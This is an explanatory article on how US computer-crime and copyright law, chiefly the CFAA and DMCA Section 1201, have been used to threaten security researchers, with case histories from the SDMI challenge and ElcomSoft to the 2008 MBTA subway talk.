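# Legal threats against security researchers and the growth of research exemptions

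## How security testing can break the law

Security research is the testing of software, devices and networks for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Companies test their own products, but academics, students, consultants and hobbyists also test them, often without asking first. In the United States, this work can break two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main law against unauthorized access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Companies have used both laws to threaten and sue researchers, and prosecutors have sometimes brought charges. Over 25 years, court rulings, copyright exemptions, prosecution policies and company pledges have reduced the legal risk but not eliminated it. People who test AI models that they can reach only through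 the developer's service now face similar questions.

A 2021 dispute at Stanford University shows how legal threats usually start. Three students, Aditya Saligrama, Miles McCain and Cooper de Nicola, examined Fizz, an app (then called Buzz) on which students posted anonymously. As Saligrama recounts in *firebase insecure by default*, they found that they could get users' email addresses and phone numbers from the app's database and link every post to its author. They could also make themselves moderators. They tried this on their own account, took screenshots and reversed the change. On November 8 they sent Fizz a report with suggested fixes and agreed to publish nothing for a month. Fizz thanked them. On November 22 it told them it had fixed the flaw and attached a letter from its law firm.

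The lawyer accused the students of violating the CFAA and the DMCA and gave them five days, most of them over the Thanksgiving holiday, to promise silence or face civil, criminal and disciplinary action. Chen (2022) quoted the letter in a student newspaper article, *Fizz previously compromised its users' privacy. It may do so again*. The letter warned of up to 20 years in prison, damages for breaching the app's terms of use, and a separate conspiracy charge because the three had agreed to run the test together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, represented the students for free and disputed the claims, and the students never signed a promise of silence. Fizz published a notice to its users on December 7.

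### What a test involves

Ordinary use of a product exposes few of its flaws, so testers send it input that the designers did not expect, to see whether it crashes or leaks data. They also decompile programs (turn machine code back into something a person can read), copy software to run it under controlled conditions, and watch the traffic between a device and its server. They publish their findings so that users can protect themselves and other manufacturers can look for the same mistakes. *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (New America, 2021) describes several of these methods as routine in consumer-product tests by New America's Open Technology Institute.

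Nearly every step of security testing carries some legal risk. Sending unexpected input to someone else's server may count as unauthorized access, and as damage if the server goes down. Getting past encryption to read code may violate Section 1201. Copying a program can raise a claim of ordinary copyright infringement, but Park and Albert (2024) conclude in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, very likely protects noncommercial copies made for testing. Intercepting other people's traffic can violate the federal Wiretap Act unless one party to the communication consents.

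Research that touches only the researcher's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA, according to Park and Albert. Someone who buys a home alarm and takes it apart is therefore in a much better legal position than someone who probes the manufacturer's servers, but properly testing an alarm that works over the internet may require doing both.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The provision that worries researchers most, in the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18*), makes it an offense to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed "authorized access", and thereby obtain information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, reads as any device that can connect to the internet. Pfefferkorn also points out that the provision requires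 no harm, sets no minimum on the information obtained, and covers merely viewing it.

Liability then depends on authorization, which the statute does not define. It does define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", but this leaves unclear what "entitled" means. Courts disagreed for years over whether breaking a website's written rules was enough, until the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in 2021. A researcher may be liable even when no working technical barrier prevents access. Park and Albert cite decisions that found potential liability where a badly configured server responded to commands from anyone.

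Other provisions deal with damage, which the law defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Intentional damage is the most serious offense, followed by reckless damage. But people can commit an offense without meaning any harm if they intentionally access a computer without authorization and cause damage and loss. This could cover a security test that accidentally knocks a server offline.

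A first offense of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. An earlier CFAA conviction raises the maximum to ten years. If the act caused one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 in losses or a threat to public safety, a first offense carries up to ten years for intentional damage and up to five for reckless damage. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentences.

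The 20-year figure in Fizz's letter does appear in the statute, and the letter's qualifier, "depending on circumstances", was accurate but gave the students very little information. The figure applies to repeat offenses involving national security information or intentional or reckless damage, and to intentional damage where the offender causes or attempts to cause serious bodily injury. Nothing in Saligrama's or Chen's account suggests that any of this applied to three students who had found a misconfigured database.

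The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The plaintiff must show one of five kinds of harm, and most rely on losses of at least $5,000 within one year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted.

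Staff time counts toward the $5,000, so a company can reach it quickly, and Pfefferkorn argues that repairing the flaw the researcher reported can be enough. A company that finds its own bug treats the repair as a cost of doing business, but it can claim the same expense as a loss when an outsider finds the bug. Pfefferkorn holds that repair costs qualify even in courts that read "loss" narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit does, and therefore proposes that Congress exclude them when they are the only loss. A defendant could argue from the statutory text that a patch restores nothing, because it leaves the system better than it was before the test. Park and Albert describe the law on loss as in flux, with some courts since 2021 counting only technical harm, so a researcher who receives a legal threat can't be sure which view a judge would take.

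### Section 1201

Copyright law normally restricts copying, but Section 1201 of Title 17 of the US Code also prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can access the work. Encryption and password checks are the usual examples. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

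The word "effectively" gives researchers little help. Park and Albert report that courts have applied the ban to weak controls, including the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Most courts also reject fair use as a defense, so a researcher may be free to copy a program and still break the law by unlocking it. But working out how a lock could be defeated, without taking steps to defeat it, is not circumvention. Several courts have held that logging in with someone else's valid password is not circumvention either, though at least one California court disagreed. The lock must also guard something copyrightable. This was a difficulty for Fizz because email addresses and phone numbers are facts, which cannot be copyrighted, though its users' posts were a less clear case.

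A separate rule bans making, offering to the public or providing technology that is primarily designed for circumvention, that has little other commercial purpose, or that the seller markets for circumvention. Park and Albert think screwdrivers and general-purpose debugging equipment are safe, but specialized kits for breaking into systems may not be. No court has ruled on the common kits. The ban matters to researchers because a convincing publication often includes working code that lets others repeat the attack.

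Section 1201 contains permanent exceptions, including one for security testing with the owner's permission. Every three years, the Copyright Office's rulemaking adds temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention. Neither kind excuses a violation of the CFAA.

The money works differently from the CFAA. Under the remedies in govinfo's *Title 17*, an injured party can choose statutory damages, a sum that the court sets within a fixed range, instead of proving how much it lost. The range is $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Suppose a researcher bypasses the encryption on a device 100 times in the course of a test, and a court treats each bypass as a separate act:

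- at the minimum, 100 × $200 = $20,000
- at the maximum, 100 × $2,500 = $250,000

If the court instead treated the whole test as a single act, the award would be between $200 and $2,500. Careful testers repeat their experiments, but the statute has no rule for counting repeated runs of one technique. A court may reduce the award, even to nothing, if the defendant proves they had no reason to believe they were breaking the law, and it must do so for a nonprofit educational institution that proves the same. It may triple the award against someone who violates the section again within three years of an earlier judgment. It can also impound devices, issue injunctions and order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

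Criminal liability is narrower than civil liability because prosecutors must show that the defendant acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and later offenses carry up to ten years and $1 million. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt. Park and Albert find that prosecutors have generally pursued people who sell circumvention technology, so civil damages are the more realistic risk for most researchers.

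### Contracts, trade secrets and defamation

A researcher who complies with both statutes may still have breached a contract. Software comes with license agreements, online services have terms of service, and companies that share code in confidence usually ask for a nondisclosure agreement. Many of these agreements prohibit reverse engineering, which means analyzing a finished product to learn how it works. Park and Albert say that courts generally enforce such clauses if the researcher agreed to the contract or at least had fair notice of it. Opening an account makes it harder to deny having agreed. In one of their examples, a researcher who tests a friend's alarm system isn't bound by the friend's contract with the manufacturer, but could be liable after downloading the company's software and clicking "I agree".

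Damages for a minor breach of a product's terms tend to be small, and companies seldom sue over one. They are more likely to close the researcher's account or block access. This is a minor obstacle if the researcher can buy another copy of the product, but a serious one if the test can only be run on the company's own service. The wording of the terms can also deter researchers by itself. New America's institute limited what it tested and published out of concern about the CFAA and the DMCA, particularly because many products' terms threatened legal action or referral to the police.

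Trade secret law protects valuable information that a business keeps confidential. It seldom applies to outside researchers, because reverse engineering alone is lawful unless the researcher promised not to do it. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that harm someone's reputation. Truth is a complete defense, and on matters of public concern the company must also show that the researcher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Park and Albert advise researchers to leave out a company's motives. For example, "they ignored the problem for years" claims that the company knew about the problem and that it chose not to act, and the researcher may be unable to prove either.

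### Threats that never reach a trial

Most of these claims never come before a judge. Usually, a company or its lawyer sends a cease-and-desist letter demanding that someone stop an activity and hinting at what will follow otherwise. These letters do not come from a court, the recipient has no general duty to reply or obey, and the sender does not need a good case to write one. A letter can still change the recipient's legal position, because some courts have treated one, combined with contract terms, as evidence that a person no longer had authorization under the CFAA. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* lists as an open question whether a letter from the operator of a public website can create liability in this way. Park and Albert advise anyone who receives a letter to stop and find a lawyer.

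Much of the force of a cease-and-desist letter can come from its timing. In August 2024 the researcher Dennis Giese was due to speak about flaws in electronic locks at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Giese had shared the findings with the manufacturer Digilock months earlier, and the company had seemed interested. Its cease-and-desist letter arrived on Thursday afternoon, when the talk was scheduled for Friday morning. Lawyers from EFF happened to be at the conference and met Digilock's lawyers within two days. The company withdrew the letter, and Giese spoke on Sunday.

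A temporary restraining order goes further, because a judge signs it and a researcher who disobeys it can be punished. It is meant to preserve the status quo until the court can fully hear both sides, so a researcher can lose the right to speak before anyone has decided whether the speech was unlawful. Columbus, Ohio, obtained one in 2024 against Connor Goodwolf, who had examined city data that a ransomware gang had stolen and released, and had told a local television station what was in it. According to *Research Threats*, an online archive maintained by the disclose.io project, the city also sought $25,000 in damages for claims including invasion of privacy and negligence.

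Park and Albert observe that suing individuals also damages a company's reputation, and that firms with mature security teams avoid threats because they want people to keep reporting flaws. Some companies may still sue, even expecting to lose, to discourage other researchers. A company can treat a threat letter as routine legal work, while a student or independent researcher must find a specialist lawyer, who may charge by the hour. A university's lawyers act for the university, whose safest course may be to drop the project. The CFAA does not require a company that sues a researcher and loses to pay the researcher's legal fees. Pfefferkorn proposes adding this requirement for plaintiffs who cannot prove enough loss, partly to give people who receive threats some bargaining power.

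Even a public statement can have some of the effect of a letter threatening legal action. In May 2026, after a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse released details of unpatched Windows flaws and code to exploit them, Microsoft publicly mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with law enforcement. Security researchers took this as a threat, according to *Research Threats*. Microsoft later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone.

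As of July 2026, the archive listed 75 confirmed incidents, some outside the United States. It can include only threats that became public, and New America considers it impossible to know how many letters stopped research without a lawsuit. The Fizz and Digilock letters became public because the researchers had free lawyers and refused to back down. If the Stanford students had accepted Fizz's terms, they would also have had to keep quiet about the flaws.

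## The first copyright threats, 2000 to 2006

The music industry used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, then two and a half years old, to threaten academics who had tested its copy-protection technology at its invitation. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of more than 180 companies, wanted a standard way to stop people copying songs. In September 2000 it published an open letter asking the public to "crack" the candidate technologies. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a group from Princeton, Rice University and elsewhere that took up the challenge.

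### The challenge and the letter

Four of the six candidates were watermarks, inaudible signals hidden in a recording. For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark, plus a different song that carried it. Contestants could compare the first song's two versions to learn how the mark changed the sound, then try to remove it from the other song without spoiling the music. SDMI's website checked the results automatically. According to the complaint that EFF (2001) and other lawyers later filed for the researchers, the site accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. The researchers believed they had also beaten a fifth technology, but the site's checker for it was broken. The industry disputed in court that the attacks had worked.

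SDMI offered $10,000 per technology, to be shared among the successful attackers. Anyone who took the money had to sign over their rights and keep the details secret. Felten's group declined the money, but they had clicked "I Agree" on terms that allowed attacks only on the samples provided and only during the challenge. SDMI also reserved its rights, including those under the DMCA, over anything the terms did not expressly authorize.

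The Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference due to meet in Pittsburgh in late April 2001, accepted the group's paper after peer review. Felten sent an advance copy to Verance, the company behind one of the watermarks. On April 9 he received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a senior executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, and secretary of the SDMI Foundation. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, asked Felten to withdraw the paper and have the conference's copies destroyed. He argued that the terms had never expressly authorized publication, so publishing would break the agreement and "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA.

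The legal threat in the letter had to be based on publication, because SDMI had permitted the attacks themselves. The statutory text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* also shows that the ban on circumvention took effect only two years after the DMCA became law. That was late October 2000, when the challenge was over or nearly over. The researchers could answer that SDMI had demanded secrecy only from people who accepted its money, which implied that everyone else could disclose their findings.

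Oppenheim copied the letter to the conference's program chair, who worked at a Navy laboratory, to a Navy officer, and to Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department. In the two weeks of negotiation that followed, Verance asked for 25 changes, including the removal of whole diagrams. More than half of the requests concerned technologies other than its own watermark. The program chair announced that the paper could not go ahead without a written agreement. The program committee overruled the chair two days before the talk, but by then the authors also had to think about their employers and the organizers, and they withdrew the paper.

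### Felten v. RIAA

On June 6, 2001, eight researchers and USENIX, an association that runs technical conferences, sued the RIAA, the SDMI Foundation, Verance and the attorney general. They asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publishing the paper and related work was lawful, and that the DMCA violated the First Amendment. Because USENIX earned money from its conferences, it feared criminal charges as well as a lawsuit.

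The industry responded that it had never meant to sue anyone. Sherman (2001), in *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman*, called the lawsuit "inexplicable" and accused EFF of trying to keep its publicity going. In a letter to the judge on June 21, the RIAA (2001) promised that neither it nor SDMI would sue over the papers named in the complaint, and said that Verance had taken the same position. The group presented its work at a USENIX conference in August without incident.

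The RIAA's April letter said that disclosure "would subject" the team to enforcement actions, and lawyers at two universities took this seriously enough that Rice hired outside counsel. The team's lawyer told the court that before the researchers sued, they had received no retraction apart from a press statement. The RIAA may still never have planned a lawsuit.

Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on November 28. Federal courts can decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and Brown found none here. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records his reasoning. The companies had said repeatedly that they would not sue, the papers had been published, and the government had threatened nobody. Feeling deterred from speaking was not enough without a real and immediate threat. Brown also would not rule on papers that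 nobody had yet written. He compared the researchers to Don Quixote and suggested that they take their complaint to Congress.

### What the dismissal left open

Brown did not decide whether publishing an attack on a watermark could violate the DMCA, because a court that finds no dispute has no power to say what the law means. The industry's assurances covered three named papers and bound only the organizations that gave them. The two sides had nearly settled on those terms over the summer. The RIAA's lawyer told Brown that his side had refused to sign only because the draft did not provide for dismissing the lawsuit, and that nobody could give assurances about the future.

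The Department of Justice (2001) offered the researchers more support, arguing in its brief that a program written to advance science is not "primarily designed" for circumvention merely because someone could use it to break a digital lock. But it warned in a footnote that academic work was not automatically immune and that prosecutors would judge each person's purpose. Whether the work was lawful might also depend on who received the material and how the author marketed it. The department declined to promise that it would not prosecute conduct that hadn't happened yet, which left researchers with limited reassurance when deciding whether to publish.

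The department doubted that the law had chilled anyone. It noted that Felten had described in detail at USENIX how to defeat a particular watermark, yet claimed to be afraid to write a general article for *Scientific American*. The researchers' lawyer explained that the magazine paid its authors, which might count as financial gain and so trigger the criminal provisions. That reading may have been strained, but no court had rejected it.

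To show that they faced a real threat, researchers who wanted a ruling would have had to say that they planned to do something the statute prohibited. If they instead maintained that their work was legal, as Felten's group did, the government could agree and end the dispute. The industry also benefited from the timing. Its letter had kept the paper off the program in Pittsburgh, although the defendants pointed out that a copy was already on the internet. Its later assurances kept a judge from ruling on the letter's legal theory.

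The researchers did not appeal. In EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), Felten said they would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling" but would take the government and the industry at their word. On the day of the dismissal, Sherman of the RIAA had said that there was no dispute and that Felten was free to publish, in a statement circulated by McCullagh (*RIAA exec on dismissal of EFF-Felten case*, 2001).

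### Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

While Felten's case was pending, the government brought one of the first criminal prosecutions under the DMCA. ElcomSoft, a Russian company, sold a $99 program called the Advanced eBook Processor, which removed publishers' restrictions on copying, printing and distributing Adobe e-books. After Adobe complained to the authorities, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the program's 26-year-old lead engineer, on July 16, 2001. He had just given a talk about the program at DEF CON in Las Vegas.

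The arrest alarmed researchers because it followed a conference talk, but the indictment concerned a product. In August, prosecutors charged Sklyarov and ElcomSoft with designing and marketing a circumvention tool, and with conspiring to do so. They relied on the part of the tools ban that covers copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work once they have it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that the law prohibits supplying a tool to bypass a copy control but not the act of bypassing one, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright. The company that sold the software could therefore face more legal risk than a reader who used it to unlock an e-book at home.

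Brown considered the difference between Sklyarov and Felten to be "night and day" because Sklyarov had helped make a commercial product for the public, while Felten had shared findings with scientists. The researchers' lawyer did not think the statute drew such a clear line, and some people outside the case agreed. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, told the court that summer that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system that protects digital video on its way to a screen. According to EFF's *Felten v RIAA* archive, he withheld the details because he sometimes traveled to the United States and did not want to be arrested or sued.

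Adobe dropped its support for the prosecution after programmers protested, but the government continued the case. In December 2001, five months after Sklyarov's arrest, prosecutors released him from the case under a deal (Orlowski, 2002). He agreed to testify against ElcomSoft in exchange for immunity, according to E-Commerce Times' *Russian Firm Acquitted in Landmark DMCA Case*. In May 2002, Judge Ronald Whyte rejected ElcomSoft's constitutional challenge to the charges, so the company went to trial.

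On December 17, 2002, a jury in San Jose found ElcomSoft not guilty on all counts. EFF (2002) called the verdict a strong message to prosecutors who wanted to jail toolmakers. The verdict was less useful to other defendants. The jury decided that the government had not proved a willful violation, so the acquittal did not establish that selling the program was legal. A jury verdict also does not bind other courts, and copyright owners who sue for damages don't have to prove willfulness.

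### Sony BMG's hidden software

By 2005 record companies were selling CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. Sony BMG used a program called XCP on millions of discs. XCP contained a rootkit, a tool that hides files and processes from the user and the operating system. It hid any file whose name began with a certain string of characters, so a virus writer could hide malicious code by starting its filename with the same string. Attackers were doing this within days of the rootkit's public disclosure.

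Several people found the problem before it became public. *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (MIT Technology Review, 2006) describes how a computer user named Guarino traced strange files to Sony BMG and emailed the logs to F-Secure, a Finnish security company. F-Secure alerted Sony BMG on October 4, 2005. Felten and Alex Halderman, a Princeton doctoral student, also knew about problems with XCP almost a month before the news broke. They spent part of that time discussing the DMCA with their own lawyers and the university's. On October 31, Mark Russinovich, an independent expert, described the rootkit on a blog.

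Felten and Halderman (2005) told the Copyright Office that their delay had left millions of consumers at risk for weeks longer than necessary. They had reason to be cautious, because Felten had been through the SDMI dispute and SunnComm had threatened to sue Halderman over a 2003 paper on MediaMax, its CD protection program. The paper showed that a user could defeat MediaMax by holding down the Shift key as the disc loaded. SunnComm backed down after public criticism.

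The researchers made this claim while asking for a copyright exemption, and members of their legal team wrote the fullest account of the episode, *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007). F-Secure had not gone public during October either, so copyright law may explain only part of the silence. Still, an earlier announcement would probably have helped, because Sony BMG took no visible action on F-Secure's private warning. After Russinovich's post, Sony BMG released a removal tool that created a new security hole, and it announced a recall in mid-November. It then promised not to bring DMCA claims over legitimate research on its protection software, but the most important findings were already public by then.

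### The case for a broad ban

Copyright owners wanted a law that reached beyond piracy itself because a single published attack can undo a digital lock's protection for everyone. Breaking the lock takes skill, but following someone else's instructions takes much less. In his letter, Oppenheim made this argument about Verance's watermark, which was already in use on commercial discs. He accepted that Felten's group meant no harm but said that publication could still lead to illegal copying.

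As a compromise, Verance proposed that the researchers publish their general findings but leave out the frequencies and other measurements. The group replied in its complaint that no respectable conference would have accepted the paper with those cuts. Other scientists need such details to check a result, but pirates can also use them, so no edited paper could have fully satisfied both sides.

Felten and Halderman noted in 2005 that the makers of CD copy protection described it as a "speed bump", and cited preliminary data showing that protected albums were as easy to find on file-sharing networks as unprotected ones. This counts against those particular products, but it does not show whether a better lock, backed by a ban on tools for breaking it, would have prevented more piracy.

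### The exceptions Congress had already written

Congress had foreseen some of these problems. In a report reproduced by Digital Law Online, a committee wrote that Section 1201 should not chill legitimate encryption research and that generally available testing tools would stay legal. The final act included permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. At the Felten hearing, Brown mentioned the last two but said he could not speculate about whether they would apply.

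**Section 1201(f)** covers reverse engineering. A researcher with the right to use a copy of a computer program may bypass its access control, but only to identify the elements needed to make an independently written program work with other programs. Those elements must not already be readily available, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. Project DISCO's *Interoperability and the Copyright Office's Section 1201 Report* explains that the exception also permits tools for this purpose. The researcher may share the tools and findings solely to help programs work together.

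This requirement rules out most security research. Felten's group was removing marks from music, not connecting two programs. ElcomSoft had written its own program, but prosecutors alleged that it sold the program to remove limits on what people could do with books. The Sony BMG researchers studied a program on discs they could lawfully use, but they wanted to find out whether it endangered the computer.

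**Section 1201(g)** covers research into flaws in encryption, which the statute defines as scrambling and unscrambling information with mathematical formulas or algorithms. The work must aim to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products. It must also meet four conditions:

- The researcher lawfully obtained the encrypted copy of a published work.
- The circumvention is necessary for the research.
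- The researcher made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand.
- The act does not infringe copyright or break another law, including the CFAA.

A court must then consider whether the researcher shared the results in a way that advances knowledge or helps infringers, whether the researcher has relevant training or employment, and whether and when the copyright owner received the findings. Felten's group seemed strong on several of these points, since it had permission to attack the samples, its members were trained, and Verance had seen the paper. But a watermark hides a signal in the music without scrambling the music, so the work might not have counted as encryption research. The exception also lets researchers give their tools only to collaborators or people verifying the work, which would not cover publishing code for anyone to download. The exception does not lift the separate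 ban on tools that defeat copy controls.

That last gap would also have mattered to ElcomSoft, and the company was selling its program to the public, not sharing it with a collaborator. The music on the Sony BMG discs was not encrypted. The U.S. Copyright Office had reviewed this exception in 2000, before any of these disputes, and concluded that it was too early to recommend changes.

**Section 1201(j)** looks the most promising because it explicitly covers security testing. It allows a person to access a computer, system or network solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the owner's or operator's permission. The testing must not infringe copyright or violate other laws, again including the CFAA. A court considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether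 the tester handled them in a way that did not help infringers or intruders. Tools are allowed if their sole purpose is this kind of testing, but this exception, too, does not cover the ban on tools for bypassing copy controls.

Only the Sony BMG researchers had a serious argument that the exception covered them. Felten's group had tested music clips, not computers, and ElcomSoft's customers were opening ebooks. Mulligan and Perzanowski identify three weaknesses in the Sony BMG researchers' argument. First, the exception might not extend to a lock on someone else's music that came on a disc, since Congress wrote it after hearing from firewall developers. Second, the researchers also wanted to warn the public, which is a wider purpose than protecting the owner of one computer. Third, a federal court in New York had rejected the exception in 2000, when it ruled against distributors of code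 for unlocking DVDs, because the film studios had not given permission. Mulligan and Perzanowski consider this a misreading, because the statute requires permission from the computer's owner, and researchers can give themselves permission to test their own machines. However, a researcher planning a test in 2005 could not count on another judge to agree with that interpretation.

The researchers also had arguments that did not depend on an exception. The protected CDs played normally on Apple computers and on Windows machines with automatic loading switched off, so a court might have found that the software did not "effectively" control access to the music. Some appeals courts had also required a link between circumvention and copyright infringement, and the researchers were not copying songs to distribute them. Mulligan and Perzanowski thought these were good defenses, but raising them in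 court would still have been very expensive.

In 2006, the Copyright Office granted a temporary exemption for research on dangerous CD copy protection. Its 2017 *Section 1201 Study* recommended that Congress expand the permanent exceptions for security and encryption research. According to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research*, the changes for security testing could include broadening the definition, loosening the permission requirement, and clarifying or removing the exception's factors.

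## Hacking prosecutions and gag orders, 2002 to 2014

The copyright exceptions don't help a person accused under the CFAA. After the SDMI dispute, prosecutors used that law to prosecute a man who warned a company's customers about a flaw, and later another who helped collect email addresses from a public website. A transit agency used it to stop three students from giving a conference talk. All three cases ended in the defendants' favor, but only after the two men had gone to prison and the students had missed their conference.

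### The emails to Tornado's customers

Bret McDanel was in charge of security at Tornado Development, a company near Los Angeles that let customers read their email, voicemail and faxes on a website. The site displayed customers' login credentials in the web address, where anyone looking at the screen could read them and the next site the customer visited might record them in its logs. McDanel complained, left the company in 2000, and found eight months later that the problem remained. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Convicted Man Is No Hacker* (2003), he learned that Tornado had no plans to fix it and told former colleagues he would take matters into his own hands.

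Between August 31 and September 5, 2000, McDanel sent about 5,600 Tornado customers an anonymous email that linked to a page describing the flaw. Tornado shut down its system, tried to delete the message from customers' accounts, and eventually fixed the flaw, as Sprigman (2003) recounts in *The Federal Government's Strange Cyber-Defamation Case Against Bret McDanel*.

Prosecutors charged McDanel under the part of the CFAA usually used against people who spread viruses, which covers knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer. The government had to explain how a truthful email could damage a computer under the statute. It argued that the disclosure impaired the system's integrity because readers could use it to break in, and that the volume of messages had overloaded Tornado's servers. Judge Lourdes Baird, sitting without a jury,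 convicted McDanel in June 2002 after a nine-day trial, and he received 16 months in prison. *Prosecutors admit error in whistleblower conviction* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that Baird found the required $5,000 in harm partly in the slower servers and partly in the injury to Tornado's reputation.

The disclosure theory worried researchers because it could apply to almost any public warning about an unfixed flaw. Prosecutors also counted what Tornado did to answer customers and improve its security as part of the damage, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Opening Brief in McDanel Filed* (2003).

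The overload theory was narrower than the disclosure theory, which alone would have threatened a researcher who posted a warning on a website. Accounts of what happened to Tornado's system conflict. Krasnowski (2002) reported at the time of the verdict that a flood of messages had shut it down, and that prosecutors believed McDanel wanted revenge. Sprigman, a fellow at the Stanford center whose director handled the appeal, wrote that an ordinary mail server could easily handle 5,600 messages. But McDanel had sent them in bursts of more than six a second, so a badly built system may have struggled.

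In October 2003, after McDanel had served his full sentence, the government asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to throw out the conviction. The government conceded in its brief that releasing information about the flaw "did not by itself cause" an impairment to the system's integrity. Its lawyers maintained that they had originally acted on a "good-faith construction of the statute", according to the ABA Journal's *Computing Time for Crime*.

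A confession of error is useful to later defendants, but it is only one side's concession and does not bind judges in other cases. Jennifer Granick, the lawyer who won the confession for McDanel, encountered this limit in a Boston case five years later.

### The Boston subway talk

Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa were undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For a class taught by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, they studied the fare system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. Riders paid with a CharlieTicket, which had a magnetic stripe, or a CharlieCard, which had a radio chip. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the students found they could reprogram a CharlieTicket to hold up to $655.36.

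Each ticket carried a checksum, a number calculated from the other data on the stripe so that a machine could detect tampering. The students had worked out how to calculate it. They had advertised their DEF CON talk, scheduled for August 10, 2008, with the question "want free subway rides for life?" They planned to show that they could forge a ticket, but not to reveal the checksum method. They also planned to release general software for reading and analyzing cards.

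In late July, Ryan asked Rivest to help arrange a meeting with the MBTA. On August 4, the students met an MBTA detective, who brought an FBI agent. The students left thinking they had settled the agency's concerns and owed it only a short report. On Friday, August 8, they learned that the MBTA had sued them and MIT. A judge held an emergency hearing the next morning while the students listened by telephone from Las Vegas.

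The MBTA relied mainly on the provision that prosecutors had used against McDanel. Granick, by then at EFF, said she could not tell what "transmission" the agency was complaining about. Judge Douglas Woodlock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts replied, "It's the talk, right now it's the talk tomorrow" (*MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008*). Granick argued that a transmission had to go to a computer, and that lost fares were not damage to data or a system. Woodlock rejected both points. When Granick described the government's concession in McDanel's case, Woodlock said this case was different because the students had offered to show people how to ride for free.

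The MBTA had not yet shown any loss, but Woodlock decided that a court could act to prevent a future one, and that forged tickets would probably cost the agency more than $5,000. He barred the students for ten days from providing information, programs or code that would help anyone "in any material way" to get around the fare system's security. They could still go to DEF CON and say that the system had been compromised, but they did not give their talk. Granick had objected that they could not know which facts a clever listener could use, and that the safe course might be to cancel.

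The order did little to keep the findings secret because the MBTA had attached the students' slides and vulnerability report to its complaint. The Tech noted that anyone could read them online.

Judge George O'Toole of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts took over the case and heard it on August 19. The MBTA now wanted an injunction for the five months it said it needed to fix the problem. The statute describes a transmission, then the intentional damage that results from it, and ends, after a comma, with the words "to a protected computer". O'Toole thought the comma showed that this phrase applied to the transmission as well as the damage. The offense would then require sending something to a computer, which giving a lecture to an audience does not involve. The statute also lists "information" with programs, code and commands, which suggested a technical meaning, and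 the limited legislative history pointed to viruses and worms. O'Toole also doubted the $5,000 in losses, since nobody knew how much forgery a talk would cause. *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2008) records that he refused the injunction and dissolved the existing order, nine days after the students had been due to speak.

O'Toole's reading is more convincing than Woodlock's, under which a newspaper article about a weak lock could be a computer crime. But O'Toole called his reading only the likely meaning and said he was not settling the question. The parties settled on October 7, so no appeals court reviewed it. Two weeks later, the students met the MBTA's technical staff and began helping to improve the fare system, according to Computerwoche's *With lawsuit settled, hackers now working with MBTA*.

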